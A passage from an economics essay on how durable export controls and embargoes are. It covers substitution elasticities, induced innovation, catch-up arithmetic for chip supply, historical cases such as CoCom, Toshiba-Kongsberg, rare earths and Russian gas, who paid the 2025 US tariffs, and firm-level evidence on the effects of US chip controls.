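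The elasticity matters much less in the model's results than in the table above, probably because most producers in the model lose only a little of any input. An industry that bought a fifth of some input from the other country would end up 5.4% short of it, and the elasticity makes almost no difference when shortages are that small. The model has only 50 industries and treats everything an industry sells as interchangeable, so a basic electronic part from Malaysia counts as a replacement for an Nvidia processor. The model is therefore a better guide to a general trade war than to a ban on one irreplaceable product.

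An earlier and simpler model shows how much these choices matter. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil 2026) uses an elasticity of 1 and assumes that a country refusing to supply India sells the same goods elsewhere without losing any production, which rules out any loss to the supplier. Of the more than 3,500 foreign industries in the model, nearly all of the 20 whose refusal would hurt India most sell fuel, minerals or related materials. An elasticity of 1 makes inputs like these, on which a country spends a lot, look more important, and tends to understate the harm from losing cheap but indispensable ones. Losing 90% of an input with a weight of 0.01 reduces output by 2.3% at an elasticity of 1, but by 68% at 0.2.

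### The incentive to invent a substitute

Both network models hold technology fixed, so they leave out the main objection to the claim that refusals last, which is that a harsher denial makes a substitute worth more to whoever invents it. If a foreign chip costs $25,000 and faces a 25% tariff, a local company with an equally good chip can charge up to $31,250 before its customers prefer the import. If customers can't get the import at all, the company can charge whatever the chip is worth to them, which might be $60,000.

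Economists call the result induced innovation, and the American Civil War gave an early example. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India, whose cotton was dirtier and harder to spin. The Union navy then blockaded the Southern ports, and British cotton output fell by as much as half. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, counted patents and found a surge in the three kinds of machine that mattered most for cleaning and preparing Indian cotton. Simple improvements appeared within a year, and patenting peaked in the third year of the war. One large machine maker went through four cotton gin designs in four years. By 1868 mills were wasting 19–30% less Indian cotton than in 1862.

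A more recent case involved rare earths, which are much harder to replace. China restricted exports of them in 2010, and prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level. They stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the limits after losing a WTO case. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found a surge of patents outside China for ways to use less rare earth or none. Industries outside China that depended heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. In their model, other countries suffer considerable losses when technology is fixed, but those losses almost disappear once firms can direct their research at the shortage.

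Theory predicts that if a scarce input has a decent alternative (an elasticity of substitution above 1), inventors will improve the alternative, as British machine makers did with Indian cotton. If it has none (an elasticity below 1), they will find ways to get more out of the scarce input. This complicates the chokepoint argument, because the low elasticity that makes a refusal to sell so painful also directs research towards using less of the input.

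Still, rare earths are a limited guide to chips. China never cut the supply off completely, and the firms that adapted, such as Toyota and Hitachi, could buy every other tool and material they needed. A Chinese chipmaker has the motive to invent a substitute for ASML's machines but cannot buy many of the parts. Chips also improve each year, unlike rare earths. A motor that works without rare earths solves the problem permanently, but a chip that matches this year's Nvidia product will be out of date in a few years.

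### Guaranteed customers and learning by doing

Inventors also need a market. Britain also imported cotton from Brazil and Egypt, but each supplied only about 3% of the total, which people at the time considered too little to justify much invention. A Chinese chip designer has a similar problem when its customers can buy from Nvidia. Cutting those customers off from Nvidia solves it, and the Chinese government has added its own guarantees of demand. It has told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. It is also preparing a five-year data-centre programme worth about $295 billion, with at least 80% of the technology coming from domestic suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. If the 80%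 applied to the whole sum, those suppliers could count on about $236 billion.

Private buyers are also shifting to Chinese chips. In a June 2026 survey, Chinese technology executives said that 30% of their spending on AI chips went to local products and that they expected the share to be 46% over the following 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026). Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so American controls probably explain only part of this demand.

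Steady orders also help producers improve through practice, which economists call learning by doing. Suppose a factory's cost per chip falls by 20% each time it doubles the total number of chips it has made. A newcomer that has made an eighth as many chips as the leader is three doublings behind, so its cost per chip is nearly twice as high. It can close that gap only by producing, so it needs customers who will buy its chips while they are still worse or more expensive.

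Some of the learning crosses borders. *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to chip designers and equipment suppliers, who pass on knowledge as they work with different factories. It adds that firms can also choose to shut some countries out. Refusing to sell chips therefore increases learning in the target country by sending customers to its own factories, while refusing machines and engineers reduces it by limiting how much those factories can make and how much they learn from others. A chip ban without a machine ban could act mostly as a subsidy to the target's industry.

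### How long catching up takes

If the supplier keeps improving, the target has to grow faster than the supplier to close the gap. Let S and T be the amounts of computing power that the supplier and the target can produce today, and g and h their growth rates. After t years they produce S · e^(g·t) and T · e^(h·t). Setting these equal and taking natural logarithms gives the catch-up time:

t = ln(S/T) / (h − g)

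S/T is the gap, and g and h are continuous growth rates, each the natural logarithm of the factor by which output multiplies in a year. Suppose the supplier produces 25 times as much as the target and doubles its output every year, while the target triples its own. The logarithm of 25 is 3.22, and the growth rates differ by ln 3 − ln 2 = 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, so the target catches up in about 3.22/0.41, or 8 years. If both double their output every year, the difference in growth rates is zero and the gap never closes. These numbers are invented, though Huawei is also far behind Nvidia.

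The formula is much more sensitive to growth rates than to the starting gap. If the target immediately halved the gap, from 25-fold to 12.5-fold, it would catch up only 1.7 years sooner. If the supplier's controls slowed the target from tripling its output each year to multiplying it by 2.5, catching up would take more than 14 years instead of 8. Slowing the target's growth therefore delays it longer than a single setback does, which is an argument for controlling the machines that make chips.

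How soon the target catches up also depends on how fast the supplier grows. Thubron notes that China once provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If losing such sales reduced a supplier's research budget, and its output grew 1.8-fold a year instead of doubling, the target would catch up in a little over 6 years.

The target's shortage may look as if it is getting worse for most of this time. In the 8-year example, the difference between the two countries' output grows from 24 units to 47 in the first year and keeps growing until almost the seventh, even though the ratio shrinks from the start. The ratio falls to 5 after about 4 years, and a fifth of the leader's computing power may be enough for many purposes. Real growth rates also change. Tripling output is easier from a low base, and a country that can't get past one difficult machine may grow quickly for years and then stall.

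### Using leverage now or holding it in reserve

If every refusal to supply an input speeds up the search for a substitute, a government has to decide when to use its leverage. Suppose a country would need 8 years to replace an input if a sudden cut-off made this a national emergency, but 15 years if supply continued and it worked on a substitute only as a precaution. Cutting off supply now would deny the country the input for 8 years but leave the supplier with no further threat. If the supplier waits, its threat weakens gradually over 15 years. If it has to cut off supply after five years, the target will have done a third of the work and will need about 5.3 more years to finish at the emergency pace.

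As in Fishman's Taiwan example, waiting to restrict sales makes sense when the goal is to deter the target, but refusing to sell now works better when the goal is to deny it the goods. Waiting has an unusually large downside with AI chips, because the target can use every chip it buys in the meantime to train models.

Switching suppliers may be hard to reverse. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) describes a leading supplier that sets its price to keep weaker rivals out of the market. The supplier's government then temporarily bans sales to one customer, which pays to bring in a weaker supplier and adapt its own production. Because the customer has already spent that money when the ban ends, it goes back to the old supplier only if the price is low enough. In the model, the ban achieves its aim only if almost every possible alternative supplier stays out.

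Park assumes that the new supplier's investment pays off immediately and that its technology is already good enough to be worth buying. These assumptions fit the case behind the model, Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea, much better than EUV lithography, where no company besides ASML is close to having technology worth buying.

However, Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, found that even a temporary improvement in relations between two countries raised trade between them for five to seven years. If a temporary worsening reduces trade for as long, customers won't return as soon as a restriction is lifted.

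Fishman argues that tightening restrictions step by step is rarely wise, whatever the goal. The target starts adapting at the first step, so the pressure at best levels off. Suddenly cutting off a dependent buyer, however, can be devastating. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then granted a reprieve at Xi Jinping's request.

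Restrictions on one country also prompt others to build alternatives. After the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment network, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions.

American policy on AI chips has mixed the two approaches. From 2022 the United States refused China the best chips but still let Chinese companies rent them in foreign data centres. China's top AI laboratories continued to depend on Nvidia hardware to build their flagship models, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. When Washington restricted the rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president said this "sets everyone back in China", as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reported. Four years of partial denial had evidently not produced a full substitute, and the leverage Washington had kept by allowing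 rentals still worked.

Holding leverage in reserve also works only if the target keeps buying, which weakens the case for selling China older chips to keep it dependent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued in public that sales to China help preserve America's lead. A Morningstar analyst cited by The Business Times says those arguments alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on foreign technology. By the summer of 2026 Beijing was telling companies to find alternatives, and American officials said a "trivial" number of Nvidia processors had reached China since Washington cleared the H200.

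## Past embargoes and what weakened them

Economic models have to assume how long a country takes to replace an input it can no longer buy, and past embargoes provide some actual durations. The table compares four cases: the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, coordinated by a committee called CoCom; China's restriction of rare earths to Japan; Japan's controls on chipmaking chemicals for South Korea; and Europe's loss of Russian gas.

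| Case | Supplier's market share | Time to adapt | Leakage | Unity of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Members made most of the world's advanced technology | The Soviet Union never caught up in electronics | Large: spying, illegal sales, approved exceptions | Common lists, frequent disputes |
| Rare earths, 2010 | China, about 97% of mining | About five years for prices; Japan still partly dependent | Smuggling and relabelled exports | China acted alone; mines elsewhere expanded |
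| Chipmaking chemicals, 2019 | Japan, roughly 70–90% | One to two years for one chemical, longer for another | Small; Japan kept granting licences | Japan acted alone; rivals stepped in |
| Russian gas, 2022 | Russia, about 45% of EU imports | About two years | Russian gas kept arriving by ship | Russia acted alone; rivals sold more |

### CoCom and its lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. It grew from seven members to seventeen, including Japan and most of NATO. It was not based on a treaty. Members informally agreed to follow common lists of banned goods, and every decision had to be unanimous, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979).

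American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but it never did so. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with the East had grown to $2.5 billion, so the allies had less to lose by selling.

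The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had fallen to 170 a year after the war ended. Time's *Cutting the List* reported that in 1958, after five months of argument, the members cut it from 181 items to 118 and dropped their limits on quantities. From the mid-1960s to 1976, the list stayed at about 150 to 160 items.

By these counts, CoCom's list shrank for much of its life, which complicates one of the main lessons people draw from it. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, that controls meant for a few military technologies spread over time. An item count can hide growth, though, because one item may cover a single machine or a whole field. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, recommended controlling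 the know-how to design and make products more than the products themselves. The Defense Department then drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of technology, including software and computer networking. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers.

The United States also restricted exports of far more goods than its allies did. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) cites a count of 625 categories of goods that needed an American export licence, 70% of which weren't on CoCom's list. A Soviet buyer could often get those goods from a European company instead. In 1978 President Carter refused a licence for an American computer meant for the Soviet news agency TASS, and a French firm got the contract.

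Members could sell listed goods if they all agreed to an exception, and they usually did. The committee rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, yet it had filed nearly two fifths of all requests itself, probably because its firms led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far faster than inflation. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991), the allies agreed after the invasion of Afghanistan not to propose any more exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted.

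Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by restricting grain sales as well as technology exports. Grain has many sellers, so the Soviet Union bought more from Argentina and other countries, while American farmers lost a customer. Political pressure in the United States ended the grain embargo in 1981, but the technology controls lasted until the 1990s. Both measures restricted exports, so that alone can't explain why the technology controls lasted so much longer. Part of the reason is that grain was easy to replace, but computers and machine tools also mattered more to the Soviet military than wheat did.

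### The pipeline dispute and the Toshiba sale

The allies' worst quarrel was about a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration banned exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It applied the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American parts. European governments told their firms to fulfil their contracts anyway, and Britain and France used laws forbidding companies to comply with the ban. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union. But it did lasting damage to cooperation among the allies. By 1991 no other CoCom country had agreed to carry out intrusive checks on how foreign buyers used dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

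The most notorious leak began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machines to make quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring in the United States had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided them. The machines could cut metal along nine axes at once. CoCom barred exports of machines with three or more independent axes, so the companies told their governments that these had only two. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines, with five axes, for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

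Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to help much in judging what the controls were worth. Even the lowest estimate is about 36 times what the Soviet Union paid Toshiba Machine.

The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that, according to Norwegian police, French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Toshiba Machine at first turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. One leak tends to lead to others, because a supplier that obeys an embargo while others break it loses the sale without protecting anyone.

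CoCom could not punish its members, and each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale before the committee. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated sum of more than $100 million.

The leak shortened the time that the ban on these machines was effective, but the scandal kept the rules, including that ban, legally in force for longer. Early in 1987 a National Academies panel published an estimate that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, and pressure to loosen them was building. When the Toshiba sale became public two months later, members of Congress smashed the company's products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the affair ended any serious thought of loosening controls under President Reagan.

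### How much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused

The most direct estimate of CoCom's effect is from 1978, when Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of about two to five years. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a lead of that length means chips with about two to six times as many components. Mountain was judging his own programme, and since he described the controls as having "contributed" to the lead, it is unclear how much of it would have existed without them.

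The Pentagon later published different figures, based on documents that a Soviet engineer had passed to French intelligence. It calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. On the same assumption about doubling, the Soviet disadvantage shrank from at least 32-fold to between four- and eight-fold. But a lead of ten years or more in the mid-1970s is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of two to five years in 1978. The two estimates may have measured different things, and Pentagon officials in the 1980s were campaigning for tighter controls, so they had a reason to emphasize the harm from leaks.

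Even if we knew the exact size of the lead, we would not know its cause, because the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it did get. Lind and Mastanduno consider this perhaps the most important reason for the gap. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment put those quotas at risk. They had no competitors and little reason to please customers. The armed forces got the best engineers and materials, but few of their inventions reached civilian industry.

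The Soviet chemical industry offers a rough test of how much the CoCom embargo mattered, because it bought a good deal of Western equipment. If the embargo was the main reason other Soviet industries lagged, chemical firms should have caught up. Instead they kept depending on imports, according to the economist Philip Hanson, cited by Lind and Mastanduno. Managers at one plant made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Hanson still concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Both findings could be true if the embargo made good equipment scarce and the Soviet economic system wasted much of what arrived.

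Politics did more than technology to decide how long CoCom's rules stayed in force. Its members treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union in the 1950s, until they began treating the two equally in 1957. In the 1980s the United States loosened the controls on China because it wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. The value of approved American export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, according to Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023).

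CoCom was also losing control of supply by then. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) explains that newly industrialising countries outside the committee could make a growing number of controlled goods, so members had to persuade those countries to adopt similar rules or give up on controlling the goods. The members disbanded CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not name any target countries and lets each member decide what to sell.

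### Rare earths, chemicals and gas

In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain whose boat had collided with coast guard ships near disputed islands. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then largely stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering a ban. China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths and had already cut its export quota for the year by about 40%. The resulting price surge affected buyers everywhere outside China.

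Some Chinese exporters got round the quota by smuggling, or by shipping lightly processed alloys that it didn't cover. Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, and its manufacturers learned to use less of the metals. But once prices fell again, cheap Chinese supply helped to bankrupt Molycorp, the main American producer, in 2015. Japan still buys more than half of its rare earths from China. The shortage had ended but the dependence on Chinese supply had not, which is why Beijing could restrict exports again in 2025.

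In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. Japanese firms made roughly 70% of the world's hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon, and about 90% of its photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Korean chip factories never had to stop, because they had some stock and Japan soon began to approve licences.

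Korean companies learned to purify hydrogen fluoride themselves within about a year, and imports of it from Japan fell from $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. Photoresists were much harder to replace. Japan supplied about 93% of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2018 and still supplied about 77% in 2022, and some of the rest came from a Japanese-owned venture in Belgium. Because Japan restricted both chemicals for the same buyers on the same day, the contrast is better evidence about substitution than most comparisons between embargoes. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, but by then its hydrogen fluoride makers had lost most of their Korean sales.

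Russia had a much smaller share of its market, but Europe needed its gas every day. In 2021 it supplied the European Union with about 150 billion cubic metres, around 45% of the EU's gas imports. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it cut off one customer after another, and by September it had stopped deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany. The European benchmark gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to roughly €340 in August 2022.

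By 2023 the EU was importing about 43 billion cubic metres of gas from Russia, a fall of more than 70%. Norway and the United States sold it more gas, Germany built its first floating import terminal in less than a year, and consumers used less. The supply gap had closed in under two years, but the average price in 2023 was still about €40, twice the level of early 2021. Russia had no pipelines to send most of the lost gas to other buyers, and in 2023 its state gas company, Gazprom, made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

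### Does an improving product keep an embargo alive?

The political economist Alvin Camba argues that American chip controls will outlast Chinese restrictions on rare earths, largely because chips keep improving. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026) compares the two on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability.

He argues that a rare-earth ban does most of its damage at the start. High prices and government support then make new mines and refineries worth building, and the West already knows how to refine the metals. The ban also hurts China's own magnet makers, since shortages and speculation raise the prices they pay. Each use strengthens political support abroad for alternatives, and China has to bear the pollution from refining to keep its lead.

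According to Camba, American chip controls are more precise because Washington can set a performance limit and move it as technology improves. They also keep Chinese companies from learning to make advanced chips by working with foreign firms, as they did with telecoms equipment and electric cars. China still buys American chips below the limit, and that money helps pay for the next generation. By the time China can make the chip it was refused, American firms have a better one. If performance doubles every two years and a country stays four years behind, its best chip will always be a quarter as good as the leader's.

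The historian Chris Miller found that the Soviet Union kept trying to copy Western chips, but by the time its engineers had reproduced a plant, the technology had advanced. Copying can keep a country permanently behind even when its spies steal everything they look for.

Camba is less convincing on how the two sides would respond. He cites crash programmes such as American synthetic rubber in the 1940s to show how fast the West could replace Chinese rare earths, but gives little weight to whether China could do the same for American chips, though its government is also paying for alternatives. He also counts on China continuing to buy American chips, but few Nvidia processors have arrived there since Washington cleared the H200. Chinese companies' money that would have gone to American chips can now pay for research at Huawei. Some of China's leverage may also last, because Camba himself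 expects heavy rare earths such as dysprosium to be slow to replace.

Lind and Mastanduno expect chip controls to fare as badly as CoCom's did, or worse. They predict that the controls will keep expanding, goods will leak through, and enforcement will divide the allies. Under CoCom, the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of members' trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies have no committee to announce controls on the same day, so Chinese firms have been able to stockpile machines and chips between one government's announcement and the next. And Chinese companies, unlike Soviet ones, are good at absorbing foreign technology.

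Export rules that apply in other countries also encourage foreign firms to design American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005 under strict export rules. If chipmakers also designed out American parts, Washington would gradually lose the legal basis for applying its controls abroad.

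The prediction that chip controls would expand has so far been only partly right. The United States widened its controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. It then loosened its rules for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, but tightened them again in November 2026 with the remote-access rule that The Vanguard USA reported. This looks more like the history of CoCom's list, which grew and shrank as politics changed, than like steady growth.

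Leaks may also matter less for chips than they did for propellers. Eight milling machines could equip a shipyard for many years. A frontier AI developer needs far more chips and has to keep replacing them, so a smuggler who delivers a few hundred barely helps. Lithography machines are more like Toshiba's milling machines, because China can use the ones it has stockpiled to make chips for years. A late ban on these machines is therefore much weaker than an early one.

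Camba asks which of two restrictions would last longer, while Lind and Mastanduno ask whether chip controls will achieve what Washington wants, so they are partly answering different questions. Chip controls could outlast a rare-earth ban and still weaken year by year. Even a lasting technology gap might not be enough to achieve Washington's goals. Soviet technology trailed American technology for decades, yet the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout.

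### What four cases can and cannot establish

Even one case can disprove a general rule. Rare-earth prices fell back within about five years even though China kept most of the market, so a near-monopoly doesn't guarantee lasting leverage. Not all embargoes fade within a few years, since the Soviet Union stayed behind in electronics for as long as CoCom existed. Cases can also show how an embargo fails. For example, Toshiba Machine decided to sell because of the French sales.

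Four cases are too few to provide an average duration. They are well known because something dramatic happened, so they exclude threats that worked without being carried out. The restrictions also differed greatly in severity, from a halt of about two months to an embargo of more than four decades, so the adaptation times aren't strictly comparable. No government in these cases also put a tariff on the same product for the same buyer, so they don't allow a direct comparison between refusing a sale and taxing it.

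The biggest difficulty in comparing these cases is that they differ in several ways at once. CoCom restricted technology that was improving quickly, but its target was unusually bad at using technology. Japan, South Korea and the EU were capable economies, but most of what they lost was a product that hardly changes. China is a capable economy cut off from a product that improves every year, and none of the four cases fully matches that. Japan's restrictions on photoresist exports to South Korea come closest, since these coatings must improve with each new generation of chips, and South Korea was still buying most of them from Japan three years later. But Japan continued to license the exports, so it is unclear how quickly Korean firms could have managed without them.

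## What trade and company data show about tariffs and chip controls

Past embargoes have no comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Recent tariffs and export controls applied to some products and companies but not to similar ones. Researchers can compare the two groups to estimate how much of a change the measure caused. They have mostly used this method to study who bears the cost, which is easier to measure than how long the effect lasts.

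### Who paid the tariffs

The average American tariff rose from 2.6% to 13% during 2025. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether foreign exporters cut the prices they charge before duty. Because prices also change for other reasons, the study controls for the average price change of the same product from all countries, and of all goods from the same country in the same month. For a Chinese lamp, this leaves the part of the price change not explained by price trends for lamps or for Chinese goods in general.

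Exporters absorbed 6% of the tariff from January to August 2025 and 14% in November, and American firms and consumers paid the rest. The same method had shown that exporters absorbed none of the 2018–19 tariffs. At the November rate, a 13% tariff made a product about 11% more expensive to import, and the exporter received about 2% less for it. Any losses to foreign sellers therefore came mainly from lower sales, not lower prices.

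Other studies also found that Americans paid nearly all of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Kiel Institute's *America's own goal* (2026) analysed more than 25 million shipments worth almost $4 trillion and found that exporters absorbed about 4% of the cost. In *The Incidence of Tariffs*, Gopinath and Neiman (2025) first estimated that Americans paid almost 100%, then put the share at 92% in the published version. They also found that tariffs were much lower in practice than on paper. The average announced rate was 27% in September 2025, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs*, but exemptions, shipping delays and weak enforcement roughly halved it.

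WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock* disputes these results, arguing that exporters' share of the tariff is larger when large trade flows count for more than small ones. Suppose one exporter sells $91 million of goods and absorbs half the tariff, while nine others sell $1 million each and absorb none. The average exporter absorbs 5% of the tariff, but exporters as a group absorb about 46% of the total. In data covering more than 95% of American goods imports, prices before duty fell to 7–9% below their 2024 average as tariffs rose.

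Those prices are unit values (a shipment's value divided by its quantity), so they also fall when importers switch to cheaper versions of a product. Gopinath and Neiman repeated their analysis using official import price data, which are less prone to this problem. In the ten sectors with the largest tariff increases, 90–114% of the tariff reached American import prices, according to UChicago News' *Who’s really paying for the Trump administration tariffs?*. This supports the higher estimates, though the largest exporters may still have cut their prices more than most other exporters did.

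Tariffs keep raising costs at home for some time. In *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices*, Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026) estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. They attribute over a third of that effect to goods made in the United States, whose makers paid more for imported parts or faced less competition, and this part took nine to twelve months to appear. In surveys that Liberty Street Economics (2026) published in July, nearly half of the firms that had paid tariffs still planned to raise prices further.

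### Where the trade went

China supplied nearly 25% of US non-oil imports in 2017, about 15% in 2024, and less than 10% in the first eleven months of 2025. Mexico and Vietnam gained the most. The first fall followed tariffs that raised the average rate on Chinese goods by 9 percentage points in 2018–19, and the second came when China faced higher tariffs than any other major supplier. The timing fits Boehm and colleagues' finding that trade takes seven to ten years to adjust fully, but rising Chinese wages and the pandemic also gave companies reasons to move away from China.

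The import figures probably overstate how much American business China lost. If a Vietnamese factory puts $80 of Chinese parts into a $100 product, American customs officials record $100 of imports from Vietnam. China has lost the assembly work but still sells the parts. The figures also don't distinguish goods made in new Vietnamese factories from Chinese goods that exporters merely relabel in Vietnam, so they don't show how much trade exporters rerouted through third countries.

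The sudden tariff increases on Brazil and India in August 2025 allow a cleaner test. Fortune (2026) reported from the Kiel study that after the American tariff on Indian goods reached 50%, India's exports to the United States fell by 18–24% compared with its exports to the European Union, Canada and Australia. The comparison rules out causes within India that would have affected all of its exports, such as a bad harvest. But it exaggerates the fall if Indian firms sent the unsold goods to those other markets. If sales to the United States fall by 10% and sales elsewhere rise by 10%, the gap between them is 18%. The study found that Indian exporters were redirecting their sales, which is why they didn't need to cut prices.

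According to Fishman, American tariffs sharply reduced Brazil's and China's sales to the United States, but both countries found enough customers elsewhere to set records for total exports in 2025. They made up the lost sales within a year, although the tariffs may still have cost them money. Exports grow in most years, so the totals might have been higher without the tariffs, and some of the redirected goods may have earned less. American tariffs on China have had a lasting effect on trade between the two countries, but much less effect on China's total exports.

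### What export controls cost suppliers

When an export control blocks a sale, there is no price to track, so researchers study the companies that would have made the sale or the purchase. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) and *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) are the main studies of suppliers. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) are the main studies of Chinese companies.

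| Study | Affected companies | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | 126 American suppliers of Chinese firms on US control lists | Exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, without a listed customer | Revenue down 8.6%, jobs down 6.6% |
| CSIS | Chip companies affected by the October 2022 controls | Unaffected companies among the same 30 | Research spending up 68%, against 27% |
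| Liu and colleagues | Chinese importers of 59 controlled types of product | Chinese importers of 18 types dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List | Unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33% |

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. When a Chinese company is added to it or a similar list, some American firms lose a customer while their competitors do not. Crosignani and colleagues used a database of business relationships to find these suppliers, then followed them from three years before the listing to three years after.

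The suppliers also ended 50–75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than comparable firms did, probably because they feared that the goods would be resold to listed companies or that more companies would be listed. They also formed about 40% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives 60–68%, but its coefficients imply 38–41%.) They did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries within three years to replace those they had lost.

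Investors expected the losses to continue. In the weeks after a listing, the shares of affected suppliers fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The drop was worth $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, but investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. These costs are large enough to give suppliers a reason to lobby against the controls, which could affect how long the controls stay in law.

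Most of this evidence comes from before the October 2022 chip controls, since the company accounts end in 2022, and it covers many industries besides chips. The CSIS study is about the chip controls specifically. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, took the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares and used their managers' statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. He compared research spending in the two years before and after October 2022, giving each company equal weight so that very large ones such as Nvidia would not dominate the averages.

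The affected companies increased their research spending much faster than the others, but probably not because of the controls. The controls covered the chips and machines behind the AI boom, so the affected companies had the fastest-growing market. If the boom alone would have raised their research spending by 80%, the controls held it back by 12 percentage points, but if the boom would have raised it by only 60%, the controls did no harm. The study's data can't establish which is true, and new government subsidies for chipmakers further complicate the comparison. The study does show that the affected companies could afford much more research than before, despite any losses from the controls.

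Schumacher also looked at the companies affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, which came before the AI boom. Their research spending rose by about 30% over the next two years, the same as at other chip companies, and their patent filings rose by 21%, compared with 12% at the others. This is better evidence that losing one large customer did not damage innovation. It also fits the New York Fed's finding that suppliers lost revenue and cut jobs but kept investing.

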